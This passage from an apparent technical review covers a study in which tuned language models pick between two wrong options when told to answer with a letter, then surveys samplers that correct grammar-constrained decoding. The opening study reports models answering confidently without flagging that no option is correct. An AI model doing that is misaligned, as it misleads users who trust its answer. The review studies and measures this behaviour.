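*Wait, that's not an option* (Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions with two options, both wrong. One example asks for the sum of 0 and 0 and offers only 1 and 4, with the instruction "Respond solely with A or B". A reply passed if it pointed out that neither option was right or gave the correct answer anyway. A control version with one correct option checked that the models could do the arithmetic.

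GPT-4o answered every control question correctly, but under the standard prompt it never rejected a pair of options that were both wrong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never did. When the prompt warned that the correct answer might be missing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose to 99%, while GPT-4o's stayed below 1%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least, was able to reject wrong options even though it rarely did so under the standard prompt. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still picked an option when random nouns such as "chair" and "apple" replaced the numbers.

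For a few open models, the researchers could compare versions from before and after tuning. These are the scores on arithmetic under the standard prompt:

| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math 7B | 99% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80% | 39% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 92% | 12% after instruction tuning, 100% after preference tuning |

Góral and colleagues conclude that tuning can weaken a model's readiness to question its instructions. However, while training on examples of instructions and answers lowered DeepSeekMath's score to 12%, further training on feedback raised it to 100%, higher than before either stage. Qwen2.5 14B also showed no decline on MMLU questions.

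The base models may have scored highly without recognising that the question was bad. A base model has had little training in obeying a demand for a single letter, so it may work out the sum and write the result, which counts as a pass. In that case, tuning trained the model to comply with the format, and it stopped making corrections as a side effect. Consistent with this explanation, the retested models scored higher when the prompt didn't demand a letter, and also when they could reason first. Llama 3.1 405B scored 42.5% with the original wording but averaged 80% over six similar wordings, so individual figures may not be stable.

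Refusals were more common when the wrong options were also dangerous. A model that never corrects a wrong sum can still decline to choose when the options could cause harm. On fifty questions where every option was unsafe or plainly wrong, such as one on household bleach, GPT-4o declined 88% of the time under the standard prompt and 68% when the prompt required a choice.

The researchers suspected that human raters may have passed on the same habit. They gave fifty people 27 ordinary questions and three with no correct option. On average, participants caught about two of the three, and 14 people caught none. The paper's claim that over 80% struggled doesn't fit these results, since at least 29 people must have caught all three. In a sample of fifty knowledge questions from a public preference dataset, more than 40% of the preferred replies were wrong. A model trained on such data might learn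 to favour an answer over a correction, but the researchers didn't train one to test this.

### The causes these studies isolate

The studies differ in whether a mask was active and whether the format let the model decline, so each can identify only some of the possible causes.

| Study | Mask | Way to decline within the format | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman, required fields | No | Only disclaimers in text | Compliance with a prompt whose schema has no escape value |
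| Usman, required fields enforced | Yes | Only disclaimers in text | A grammar without an escape value, in models that seldom declined anyway |
| Usman, escape values enforced | Yes | Yes | Failure to use an escape value, which also occurred without the mask |
| Setiawan | Yes | Yes | The effect of the evidence, with the grammar held constant |
| Lee | With and without | Yes, "None" | The mask as a whole, including any refusals that the grammar excludes |
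| *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* | With and without | Yes, "None" | The mask and the JSON format together |
| Wang and colleagues | Only in the scoring | "Refused", on survey questions | The exclusion of replies that don't start with a letter |
| Epifantsev and colleagues | No | No | The prompt's request for a letter |
| Góral and colleagues | No | No | The prompt's request for a letter, before and after tuning |

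The evidence is strongest for the prompt as a cause of lost refusals, since it changed the behaviour of several models with no mask in use. A grammar that doesn't allow refusals removes prose refusals by definition, and Haiku's forty refusals suggest that some models could lose many this way. None of the experiments isolates the effect of misweighting, because none compares masked decoding with exact conditioning on the same prompt and grammar.

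## How can repeated sampling correct the masked distribution?

A researcher who wants to find out whether masking gives refusals too little weight needs to compare masked outputs with outputs from the exact distribution. Computing that distribution is usually impractical, but a program can approximate it by sampling several outputs from the model and using the model's probabilities to discard, reweight or replace some of them. The methods for doing this differ in accuracy and in how many outputs they must sample for each one they return.

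### Why the exact distribution is hard to compute

The exact next-token rule needs the future validity after each permitted token, which is a sum over every valid way of finishing the text. If the probability of a phrase depended only on the grammar rule that produced it, a program could compute one total for each placeholder in the grammar and combine the totals. But Park and colleagues explain that although a string's validity can be broken down rule by rule, the model's probability for the last token depends on every token before it. The same closing field may be likely after one opening and unlikely after another, so the program would need a separate total for every prefix. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* that this obstacle remains even for very simple grammars.

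The grammar can be a second obstacle. Nie and colleagues prove that computing future validity exactly is #P-hard for general context-free grammars, which generate strings by replacing placeholders according to rules. This holds even if the model gives each token a fixed probability regardless of context. #P is a class of counting problems, such as finding how many solutions a puzzle has, and nobody knows an efficient algorithm for the hardest of them.

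The proof starts from one of those hardest problems, which is to count the strings of length n that a grammar allows. Suppose a model picks each token uniformly from an alphabet of s symbols. The future validity of a first token y is then

Φ(y) = (number of valid strings of length n that start with y) ÷ sⁿ⁻¹

Anyone who could compute Φ efficiently could count the grammar's strings by multiplying Φ for each first token by sⁿ⁻¹ and adding the results. In the five-bit grammar from earlier, Φ is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. Multiplying by 2⁴ gives 1 and 16, which add up to the grammar's 17 strings.

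This result covers worst cases. The counting is hard for ambiguous grammars, in which several sequences of rules can produce the same string, but JSON's grammar is not ambiguous. The main obstacle for a typical schema is therefore the language model.

### Discarding invalid outputs

Rejection sampling gives exact outputs without this calculation, but it needs 1 ÷ Z attempts on average, where Z is the valid mass, so it is slow when few outputs are valid. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write test files for the SQLite database engine, and only 2 of 500 outputs fitted their grammar. The researchers had deliberately left out of the prompt some details that the grammar required, such as a line setting a timeout, so describing the format would probably have produced more valid outputs.

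Longer outputs take more attempts. Melcer and colleagues consider a model that makes an error at each token with a fixed probability. If that probability is 1%, a 500-token output is valid only about 0.7% of the time, so it takes around 150 attempts on average to get a valid one.

### ASAp

Park and colleagues proposed adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), a method that improves with each sample. It keeps an upper bound on the future validity of every prefix and uses this bound in place of the true value in the exact next-token rule. The bound starts at 1 for every prefix the grammar permits, so the first output comes from the masked distribution.

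Suppose a model constrained by the earlier five-bit grammar always writes five bits and gives 0 and 1 equal probability, and the first masked sample is 00000. ASAp works backwards through the sample, updating the bound for each prefix. It multiplies the model's probability for each permitted next token by the current bound after that token, and the sum of these products is the new bound. After 0000, the model gives probability 1/2 to a 1, which the grammar forbids, so the bound for 0000 drops to 1/2. The bound halves again at 000, 00 and 0.

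| Prefix | Bound before the sample | Bound after the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 000 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 00 | 1 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bounds for the two possible first bits now equal the true future validities, so the second sample already follows the exact distribution.

ASAp's correction after one sample depended on chance here. If the first sample had been 10110, for example, every bound would have stayed at 1, because the grammar forbids nothing after a 1, and ASAp would have drawn the second sample from the masked distribution again. Averaged over the possible earlier samples, 00000 has a probability of 50% on the first draw, 28% on the second and 17% on the third, and it approaches the correct 6% as the draws continue.

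Park and colleagues prove that the bound never falls below the true future validity. The gap is the total probability of the invalid continuations ASAp hasn't yet found. They also prove that the gap approaches zero as the number of samples grows, provided the model gives vanishing probability to endless text. The proof doesn't establish how many samples this takes, or that each one brings the distribution closer to the target.

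A sample can also push the distribution further from the exact one, because ASAp treats any branch it hasn't explored as fully valid. Suppose a model starts with "declined" or "answered" with equal probability. After "declined", it stops half of the time and otherwise adds an explanation that the grammar forbids. After "answered", it names one of twenty equally likely causes, then stops half of the time and otherwise adds a forbidden caveat. Both openings have a future validity of 0.5, so masking is already exact and produces refusals in 50% of outputs. If ASAp draws the refusal first, its bound on future validity falls to 0.5 for "declined" but stays at 1 for "answered", so the next sample is a refusal with probability one third. That probability rises to 40% after ten different causes have been drawn and returns to 50% only after all twenty have. ASAp's early samples can therefore contain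 too few refusals when a refusal has only one wording, even if masking produced them at the right rate.

Park and colleagues tested ASAp with Mistral-7B on 36 problems and drew 2,000 samples per problem with each method. Thirty of the problems asked for a short program that met a formal specification, and six asked for the grammatical structure of an English sentence. For each problem, they compared an expected value under each method with its value under the target distribution. The table shows the sum of the squared differences for each group of problems.

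| Task | Problems | Masking | ASAp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that manipulate text | 15 | 2.259 | 1.242 |
| Programs that manipulate bits | 15 | 1.852 | 0.802 |
| Sentence structure | 6 | 0.109 | 0.159 |

ASAp came closer to the target on both kinds of program but not on the sentences, though six problems are too few to show much. On some problems, its KL divergence from the target had barely fallen after 2,000 samples.

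ASAp had a mixed effect on correctness. It solved nearly the same set of problems as masking. On one problem, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, compared with 12 under masking, but on another it produced only 69 correct samples to masking's 363. On the text-manipulation problems that both solved, ASAp's samples were correct 73% less often. Park and colleagues note that masking sometimes happens to favour the most likely output, and a biased sampler can then do better than one slowly approaching the right distribution.

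Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues later found that 100 ASAp samples on the SQLite task were further from the target than masked samples. They don't identify the cause, but ASAp's optimistic estimates for unexplored branches would produce this result when a grammar allows far more strings than ASAp can explore.

### Constrained adaptive rejection sampling

CARS, a method by Parys and colleagues, keeps ASAp's record of invalid prefixes but samples from the model without a mask. If the output is invalid, CARS discards it, records the continuations the grammar forbids along its path, and samples again with those continuations removed.

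An older method, adaptive rejection sampling, records only the point where the output failed. CARS also records every forbidden token at each earlier position, which the parser can list in a single query. Suppose the model with equal bit probabilities writes 00010, which breaks the five-bit grammar at the fourth bit. Adaptive rejection removes the prefix 0001, which carries 1/16 of the probability. CARS also removes 01 and 001, for a total of 7/16. The proportion of valid draws, initially 17 in 32, rises to 17 in 30 under adaptive rejection and 17 in 18 under CARS. CARS can also remove invalid strings after a valid draw. If it draws 00000, it removes all of them, so every later draw succeeds.

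The outputs CARS accepts are exact from the first one onwards. If R is the total probability of everything CARS hasn't yet removed, the next draw produces a valid string w with probability P(w) ÷ R. R is the same for every string, and CARS only removes invalid strings, so the valid ones keep their relative odds. ASAp loses this property because it samples with the mask. At a prefix it hasn't visited before, the mask moves the probability of the forbidden tokens onto the permitted ones, whereas CARS would let the model write a forbidden token and then discard the whole output.

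The acceptance rate of CARS also provably never falls. The expected gain per draw shrinks over time, so the software can eventually stop updating the record and keep sampling from the same distribution without losing exactness.

The table shows the number of draws needed for 100 valid outputs. In the XML task, the prompt didn't include the grammar, and the researchers stopped each method after 2,000 draws. In the molecule task, they prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for chemical formulas of three given classes and counted only distinct molecules.

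| Method | XML documents | Molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rejection | More than 2,000 | 793 |
| Adaptive rejection | More than 2,000 | 220 |
| Removing invalid first tokens only | 893 | 765 |
| CARS | 440 | 183 |

CARS therefore accepted about 23% of its draws on XML, 55% on molecules, and 77% on a JSON task, where it needed about 130 draws. Its advantage over adaptive rejection is greatest when the grammar permits only a few tokens at each step.

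CARS does badly when invalid outputs share little text. If a grammar requires a particular token at position 20, each failed draw rules out only one of a vast number of ways to reach that position. On one SQLite task, no exact method produced 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 draws. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, only the version that removes invalid first tokens succeeded, which is odd because CARS also removes those tokens.

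This suggests that, for a schema, the number of draws CARS needs depends on where in the output the model breaks the format. Prose refusals fail at the first token, so a single draw rules out all of them. Ruling out a caveat at the end of a long answer takes many draws, because CARS has to sample it separately after each version of the answer.

### The Metropolis-Hastings sampler

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start from a masked output and revise it repeatedly. Every version is valid, so the software can stop after any number of steps and still have something to return. Each step works as follows:

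1. Cut the current output w at some position and keep the part before the cut.
2. Let the model write a new ending under the mask, which gives a candidate w′.
3. Replace w with w′ with a probability that depends on how likely the model finds each of them, and otherwise keep w.

This is the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution whose total is unknown. Let q(w′ | w) be the probability of proposing w′ when the current output is w. The acceptance probability is

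min{1, [P(w′) × q(w | w′)] ÷ [P(w) × q(w′ | w)]}

The algorithm is normally stated with the target probabilities, which here are P(w′) ÷ Z and P(w) ÷ Z. The valid mass Z cancels in their ratio, so the software doesn't need to compute it. The q factors correct for the mask making some strings more likely to be proposed than others.

The researchers tried three ways of choosing the cut. "Uniform" picks any position with equal probability. "Priority" is more likely to pick positions where the model was uncertain about the next token. "Restart" always discards the whole output and generates a new one.

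For Restart, the acceptance rule simplifies to min{1, a(w′) ÷ a(w)}, where a(w) is the product of the allowed masses along the string w. This is because the proposal probability of w′ is its masked probability, P(w′) ÷ a(w′). In the five-bit grammar with the equal-probability model, the product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every other valid string. The sampler therefore always accepts a move from 00000 to a string that starts with 1, but accepts a move from such a string to 00000 with probability 1/16. The probability of holding 00000 is 50% at the start, 27% after one step, 16% after two and 6.9% after five, against a target of 5.9%.

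If the sampler sometimes cuts at the beginning, it can reach any valid string from any other, so it converges to the exact distribution as the number of steps grows. The total variation distance to that distribution never increases from one step to the next, a guarantee that ASAp lacks.

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues ran the sampler with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the problems from Park and colleagues' paper. After ten steps on the bit-manipulation problems, the estimated KL divergence was lower than under masking by an average factor of 2.1 for Uniform, 2.4 for Priority and 5.1 for Restart. Restart did best even though it keeps nothing from the previous output.

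They also used the outputs as seeds for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running a program on many randomly altered inputs. Better seeds help the fuzzer reach more of the program's code. Seeds from ten steps of Priority reached 33.7% of SQLite's code branches, compared with 28.3% for seeds generated with masking. Among the three versions of the sampler, Priority had the highest coverage but was furthest from the exact distribution, while Restart had the lowest coverage and was closest. The differences were small, but they show that samples closer to the exact distribution aren't always more useful.

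In principle, a short run can also miss outputs that the masked decoder rarely produces. Suppose refusals would make up half of the outputs under exact conditioning but make up only 1% of the masked decoder's outputs. A ten-step run with Restart draws eleven masked outputs, including the initial one, so the chance that at least one is a refusal is about 10%. The final refusal rate can't be higher than that, however strongly the acceptance rule favours refusals. Uniform and Priority also draw their proposals from the masked decoder and would often keep the opening of an answer, so they could be even slower to reach a refusal.

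### Sequential Monte Carlo and partial backtracking

Sequential Monte Carlo generates several outputs in parallel and corrects them while they are still incomplete. The software samples each new token under the mask, then multiplies the partial output's weight by the allowed mass at that step. The weight of a finished string is therefore the product of its allowed masses, which is the factor that masking wrongly divided out. In the five-bit example, 00000 ends with a weight of 1/16 and every other output with a weight of 1. From time to time, the software drops partial outputs with low weights and copies those with high weights, so that it spends less computation on outputs that are unlikely to count for much. The weighted outputs approach the exact distribution as their number grows. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* applied this method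 to data-science code, database queries, molecules and goal inference. Small open models using it outperformed models more than eight times their size, though part of the gain came from extra checks, such as running the partial code, that a grammar mask doesn't include. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo*, a paper of October 2026, applies the method to small models.

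Checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 or more can be slow when the constraint is not a simple grammar. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* instead proposes drawing tokens until one is valid and estimating the allowed mass from the number of rejections. In the basic version, the sampler finds a valid token, repeats the search once, and counts the rejections across both searches. Three rejections give an estimate of 1 ÷ (3 + 1) = 1/4. The estimates are correct on average, which is enough to keep sequential Monte Carlo valid. A refined version, AWRS, never draws the same rejected token twice.

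Approximately Aligned Decoding, by Melcer and colleagues, accepts some distortion in return for speed. When the model writes a forbidden token, masking replaces that token and rejection starts again from the beginning. Melcer and colleagues' method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain. It picks the distance with the acceptance test from speculative decoding, applied to the model's distribution before and after the removal of the error. In the three-letter simulation from earlier, with eight of the nine strings starting with A forbidden, it had a KL divergence of 0.15, compared with 0.38 for masking. The method did best when the task was to write without a given vowel. Human raters scored its texts 4.5 out of 5 for quality and masked texts 3.6, since masking often just dropped the forbidden letter from words. It needed about four model calls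 for each token it kept. ASAp needed 321 and usually hit the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words. (Melcer and colleagues describe ASAp as a form of rejection without a mask, so this figure may not apply to Park and colleagues' version.)

### One answer per prompt

Most of these experiments drew a hundred or more outputs from the same prompt, which suits ASAp and CARS because they reuse the model probabilities recorded in earlier attempts. Those probabilities apply only to that prompt, so both methods start again with each new one. Most software that uses a schema needs a single answer to each prompt. With only one sample, ASAp is identical to masking. CARS returns an exact sample, but there is no limit on how long the first one may take.

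Parys and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this situation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to write a query in the database language SQL for each of 1,034 questions, constrained by a SQL grammar. The table shows how often the query returned the right result and how many outputs the model wrote per question.

| Method | Correct | Outputs per question |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection | 57.6% | 2.06 |
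| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Metropolis-Hastings, ten steps | 56.9% | 10 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with AWRS, ten parallel outputs | 56.7% | 10 |

Masking was about five points worse than every other method. The differences among the others were within the variation between repeated runs. Exact sampling took little extra compute here because the model usually wrote valid SQL unaided, so even plain rejection needed only about two attempts. The same methods would take far more compute on a task like the SQLite test files, where fewer than one output in a hundred was valid.

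Plain rejection also has the advantage of needing only the finished outputs. The other methods need the model's token probabilities and a parser that runs during generation, which developers can have with an open model but often not with a hosted service. Özgü and colleagues point out that ASAp and CARS also have to keep updating their records as they sample, so part of the computation recurs with every output.

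## Can lookahead or training supply the correction in a single pass?

The samplers that correct masking often generate several outputs for each one they return. A decoder could avoid this extra generation if it could estimate, with little computation, how likely each permitted token is to lead to a valid output, and apply the exact next-token rule using those estimates. The estimates can come from looking one step ahead in the grammar, from a small predictor trained in advance, or from a simplified copy of the language model. Another approach is to train the language model itself to work better under the mask, but this targets a different distribution.

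### Reweighting with an estimate

Let Φ̂(v) be the estimated future validity after token v. The decoder masks the model's probabilities as usual, multiplies the probability of each remaining token v by Φ̂(v), and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding log Φ̂(v) to each remaining token's logit has the same effect.

Only the relative sizes of the estimates matter. If an estimator returns the same value for every permitted token, that value cancels and leaves plain masking. This mistake raises no error, so Nie and colleagues added software tests for it. Estimates can also be far too high and still work, provided they are all too high by the same factor. If the true values for the two permitted tokens are 0.001 and 0.002, estimates of 0.1 and 0.2 give exactly the right probabilities.

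Nie and colleagues also bound the error that a poor estimate causes at one step. Let δ be the largest difference between estimated and true future validity among the permitted tokens, and let Φ̄ again be their average true future validity under masking. If δ is smaller than Φ̄, the total variation distance between the corrected and the exact next-token distributions is at most

δ ÷ (Φ̄ − δ)

To see why, write q(v) for the masked probability of v. The exact probability is q(v) × Φ(v) ÷ Φ̄. The corrected probability is q(v) × Φ̂(v) divided by the average estimate, which is at least Φ̄ − δ. Errors in the numerators contribute at most δ ÷ (Φ̄ − δ) to the summed differences, and the error in the divisor adds at most the same amount. Total variation distance is half the summed differences. Over a whole output, the distance is at most the sum of the per-step distances, averaged over the prefixes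 the decoder reaches.

The bound is of little use when valid outputs are rare. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.1 at one step, the error δ must be no larger than the average future validity Φ̄ divided by 11. That allows an error of about 0.045 if Φ̄ is 0.5, but only 0.00009 if Φ̄ is 0.001. In the example with estimates of 0.1 and 0.2, the bound doesn't apply because δ is 0.198, far larger than Φ̄, even though the correction is perfect.

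A second bound avoids this problem by using relative error. If every estimate is within a fraction ε of the true value, the distance is at most ε ÷ (1 − ε), however rare valid outputs are. For an error of 10%, the distance is at most 0.11. Such an estimator is hard to find, because a token that almost always leads to a dead end can have a true value thousands of times smaller than its estimate.

### One step of lookahead

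The cheapest estimate that Nie and colleagues tested asks the parser which tokens it would permit after v, and adds up the model's probabilities for them:

Φ̂(v) = Σ P(u | prefix), over every token u permitted after prefix + v

This sum should use the probabilities P(u | prefix + v), but computing them requires running the model once for each candidate v. The faster version reuses the probabilities from the current step, so it assumes that the choice of v doesn't affect what the model would write next.

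In the five-bit grammar with the equal-probability model, this assumption holds at the first bit. The estimate is 1/2 after a 0, because the parser permits only another 0, and 1 after a 1. The corrected probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/3, compared with 1/2 under masking and 1/17 under exact conditioning. It remains above 1/17 because one step of lookahead accounts for only the first of the four forced zeros.

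The assumption fails in the colour example. After "green", "blue" or "red", the parser permits only the end marker, so the version that uses less compute gives all three words the same estimate, the end marker's probability at the start of the reply, and the distribution doesn't change. Running the model after each colour instead gives estimates of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.875, which restore the exact distribution.

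Nie and colleagues used their toy model to compare several estimates of future validity on balanced brackets. Sampling random continuations gives a direct estimate, which is the share that turn out valid.

| Estimate of future validity | Total variation distance | Extra model runs per position |
|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step, current probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step, recomputed probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
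| Four random continuations per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight random continuations per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact calculation in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

The low-compute version reduced the distance by 14%. The exact calculation reduced it by 97%, and the remaining 3% was sampling noise. The error bound is too loose to be useful for any of the approximate rows. Even with 64 continuations per candidate, the bound is 1.06, above the maximum possible distance of 1, while the measured distance was 0.036.

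The low-compute version increased the distortion in three of four small JSON languages, by 0.02 to 0.04, and almost removed it in the fourth, reducing the distance from 0.247 to 0.008. Nie and colleagues attribute the increases to the independence assumption, because a single token in these languages can change the whole set of valid continuations. With Qwen3-8B, distortion also increased in two of three overlapping sets of further JSON languages. In one, the average distance rose from 0.462 under masking to 0.548. On brackets, a one-step variant reduced Qwen3-8B's distance from almost 1 to 0.032, probably because nearly the whole gap came from one decision, whether to write any brackets.

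Nie and colleagues also trained a small neural network to predict future validity from features such as the number of valid strings below each branch. It averaged a distance of 0.326 when trained on three of the toy JSON languages and tested on the fourth, compared with 0.565 for one-step lookahead. A similar predictor for Qwen3-8B, tested on fourteen unseen JSON languages, reduced the distance only from 0.510 to 0.498.

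Most of their speed figures come from a cost model, but they also timed lookahead in a working engine that combines masking with speculative decoding. Qwen3-8B produced 87.1 tokens per second with masking alone and 84.7 with a low-compute version of lookahead. Recomputing the probabilities for the four most probable candidates lowered the speed to 60.9. The test used open schemas, so it couldn't measure whether either version brought the outputs closer to the exact distribution.

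### Exact tables for small grammars

The exact calculation uses dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing stored answers to smaller ones. It starts from complete valid strings, whose future validity is 1, and works backwards, computing each prefix's value from the stored values of prefixes one token longer.

The table can be small even when there are many valid strings. In one test, Nie and colleagues used a biased coin that produces 1 with probability 0.70 and a grammar that accepts 30-bit strings with at most fifteen 1s. There are 614 million such strings, but which continuations are valid depends only on the position and the number of 1s so far, so the table has 496 entries and takes less than a millisecond to fill. Masking had a distance of 0.909 from the exact distribution because it reached the limit of fifteen 1s too early and could then produce only 0s. The exact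 rule lowers the probability of starting with a 1 from 0.70 to 0.482.

This works because each coin flip is independent of the earlier ones. With a language model, the table needs a separate entry for every prefix, and the program has to run the model at each one. For a JSON language with 2,000 strings, Nie and colleagues needed a structure with 4,232 entries. A new prompt changes the probabilities and requires a new table. They estimate that exact correction is as fast as masking, but the estimate assumes the table is already built.

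A program that has run the model on every valid string doesn't need token-by-token correction, since it can sample a string directly in proportion to its probability. Exact conditioning by this method is practical for a single field with a dozen fixed values. It soon becomes impractical as fields are added, because ten fields with five values each allow nearly ten million combinations.

### Learning the correction from the parser's state

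SHIM, which Özgü and colleagues published in August 2026, trains a small predictor in advance for each combination of model and grammar. The preparation has four steps:

1. Draw 1,000 completions from the model without a mask.
2. Replay each one through the parser, and record the parser's state, the lexer's state and the token the model wrote at every position.
3. Label all the records from a completion as valid if the finished text parses, and as invalid otherwise.
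4. Fit a predictor that estimates the probability of a valid label from the record.

The lexer groups characters into units of the grammar, such as operator names, and its state holds detail that the parser's state lacks. One of the grammars Özgü and colleagues tested has the operators bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the model writes "(bv", the parser's state hasn't changed since the bracket because the operator is incomplete, but the lexer has already narrowed the options to those three names.

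The predictor estimates future validity. If 30% of the records with a given state and token come from completions that parse, it should predict about 0.3 for that combination. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each permitted token. The mask still applies, so every finished output remains valid. For the five-bit grammar, Özgü and colleagues give ideal factors of 2/17 for a 0 and 32/17 for a 1. The future validities, 1/16 and 1, have the same ratio, so they produce the same correction.

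SHIM gives two prefixes the same estimate whenever they share the recorded states, even if their content would lead the model to finish them differently. Its predictor also needs enough examples of both labels, and if only one free completion in a thousand parses, it has too few that parse to learn much.

The main tests used Mistral-7B-Instruct and fourteen grammars for expressions that manipulate bits. Özgü and colleagues tried a small neural network, a logistic regression on the same features, and a logistic regression that used only the next token. The table gives the KL divergence for each, averaged over the fourteen grammars.

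| Method | Average KL divergence | Grammars where it beat masking | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | – | 2.97 |
| ASAp, up to 100 samples | 0.351 | 3 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 11 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 12 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 7 | 2.45 |

With all the features, SHIM's divergence was less than a quarter of masking's. The logistic regression was faster than masking, although it does more work per token. Özgü and colleagues suggest that this is because masking more often leads the model into branches that take many tokens to complete under the grammar.

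These divergences cover only the valid strings that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model, and the researchers rescaled both distributions to sum to 1 over that set. The measure therefore ignores any probability that a method gives to other valid strings. A decoder that produced strings outside the set half of the time could still score close to zero if it kept the right proportions within the set, so all the figures may understate the distortion.

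Results on SQL were mixed. On three of four queries, both full-feature versions came closer to the target than masking. On the fourth, the only one that joined two tables, masking had a divergence of 0.251 and the two versions had 0.375 and 0.431. The version that was given only the next token varied most. It was the best method on a query that searched for the word "Scanner", with a divergence of 0.128. On a query whose database had near-duplicate column names, such as "Num_of_Audience" and "NumOfAudience", its divergence was 1.986, compared with 0.082 for masking.

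ASAp was also much slower in the SQL tests, averaging 80 seconds per output, compared with less than 5 for masking and every version of SHIM. One output under the full SQL grammar took ASAp about 84 minutes.

Özgü and colleagues compared the other samplers with SHIM only on efficiency. The Metropolis-Hastings sampler took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM for each valid output. CARS took 3.4 to 4.2 times as long to return its first valid output and rejected 44% to 62% of its attempts. Taking about four times as long may be reasonable, since CARS, unlike SHIM, produces exact samples.

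SHIM also needs preparation time. Generating 1,000 free completions at 3.4 seconds each takes nearly an hour if done one after another, although software can batch them. Fitting the predictor takes at most five minutes. Compared with ASAp, the logistic regression would recover that time after about 260 outputs. This assumes that one predictor serves many requests, as Özgü and colleagues intend. But their benchmark seems to pair each grammar with a single problem, so it doesn't test whether a predictor trained on one prompt suits another. In production, the same schema is typically used with a different document on every request, which may change the model's chance of finishing validly.

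### Calculating with a simpler copy of the model

*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Ctrl-G, which calculates future validity with a simpler model in place of the language model. This surrogate is a hidden Markov model trained to approximate the language model's outputs. It generates text by moving among a fixed number of hidden states, and both the next token and the next move depend only on the current state. A program can therefore store one total for each combination of hidden state, position in the grammar and number of tokens left, instead of one for every prefix. Ctrl-G computes future validity exactly for the surrogate, then uses the result to reweight the language model's next-token probabilities.

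Ctrl-G requires the constraint to be a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states in which each symbol leads to one next state. Such a machine can require a keyword, limit a field to a list of values or cap its length. It can't track unlimited nesting, so Ctrl-G can't directly handle general context-free grammars such as SQL's, as Özgü and colleagues point out. A JSON schema with a fixed depth is still possible in principle, because the automaton can have separate states for each level. GeLaTo, an earlier system of the same kind, handles only keyword constraints.

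A surrogate of the whole model is much larger than a predictor of future validity. Ctrl-G paired a language model of seven billion parameters with a hidden Markov model of two billion, whereas SHIM's predictor is less than two megabytes. Ctrl-G outperformed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at inserting text under logical constraints, according to the 2024 paper. This result measures task performance, not how closely the outputs followed the language model's conditional distribution.

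In a single pass, any error in the surrogate's estimates carries over into the output. Dang and colleagues instead use the surrogate to guide sequential Monte Carlo, whose weights correct the remaining error. Their method guarantees a valid output within any token budget and needs far fewer parallel outputs than the same sampler guided by masking. They tested it on tool calls, sentences with required words, and SQL queries, expressing the constraints as finite automata.

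It is unclear how closely a surrogate has to resemble the language model. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026), a paper on generating action plans, compared a trained surrogate with a uniform one, and each scored a few points higher on some tasks. The trained one did better where the automaton left many continuations open and the training text covered them, but on one such task the difference was only 42 to 41. This suggests that much of the practical benefit comes from the structure of the constraint. However, the system always chose the highest-scoring token, so the results don't show which surrogate would sample more faithfully.

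Constrained decoding took 20.6 milliseconds per token, about the same as the 20.9 for unconstrained decoding, but the system also spent about three seconds per task building automata.

### Training the model under the mask

*GrammarRL*, a paper of September 2026, moves the extra work into training. For each unlabelled input, the model samples three outputs under the mask, and a beam search under the same mask adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model then scores all four without the mask, using two rewards. The direct reward is the output's average log-probability per token given the input. The reverse reward measures how well the frozen model can reconstruct the input from the output. Training raises the probability of outputs that score better than the others in their group and penalizes moving away from the original model. The trained model then takes the most probable permitted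 token at each step, which requires the same computation as ordinary masking.

Scoring without the mask shows when the grammar has forced the model to use unlikely tokens. In one example, the model had to turn an English sentence into glosses (written labels for signs). The untrained model chose "THE" as its first token with probability 0.82. The grammar then allowed only glosses that begin with those letters, so the model had to complete "THEREFORE-DESC" with tokens to which it gave almost no probability. The masked probability doesn't reflect this, but the direct reward penalises it, and the trained model avoided the mistake.

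The table compares methods on a Llama model with one billion parameters. Higher scores are better, and compute is relative to one masked pass.

| Method | Cost | Glosses | Classifying abstracts | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, top token | 1 | 0.339 | 0.388 | 0.434 |
| Beam search | about 3 | 0.380 | 0.386 | 0.586 |
| Importance sampling, ten outputs | about 10 | 0.302 | 0.442 | 0.511 |
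| Sequential Monte Carlo, ten outputs | about 10 | 0.236 | – | 0.578 |
| *GrammarRL* | 1, after training | 0.554 | 0.400 | 0.577 |

Training raised the score of top-token decoding by an average of 9.8 points across all three tasks and three model sizes (one, three and eight billion parameters). But on named entities, the trained eight-billion-parameter model scored 0.787, while beam search with the untrained one scored 0.857. Each training run took 5 to 18 hours on one high-end GPU, and a new grammar requires a new run.

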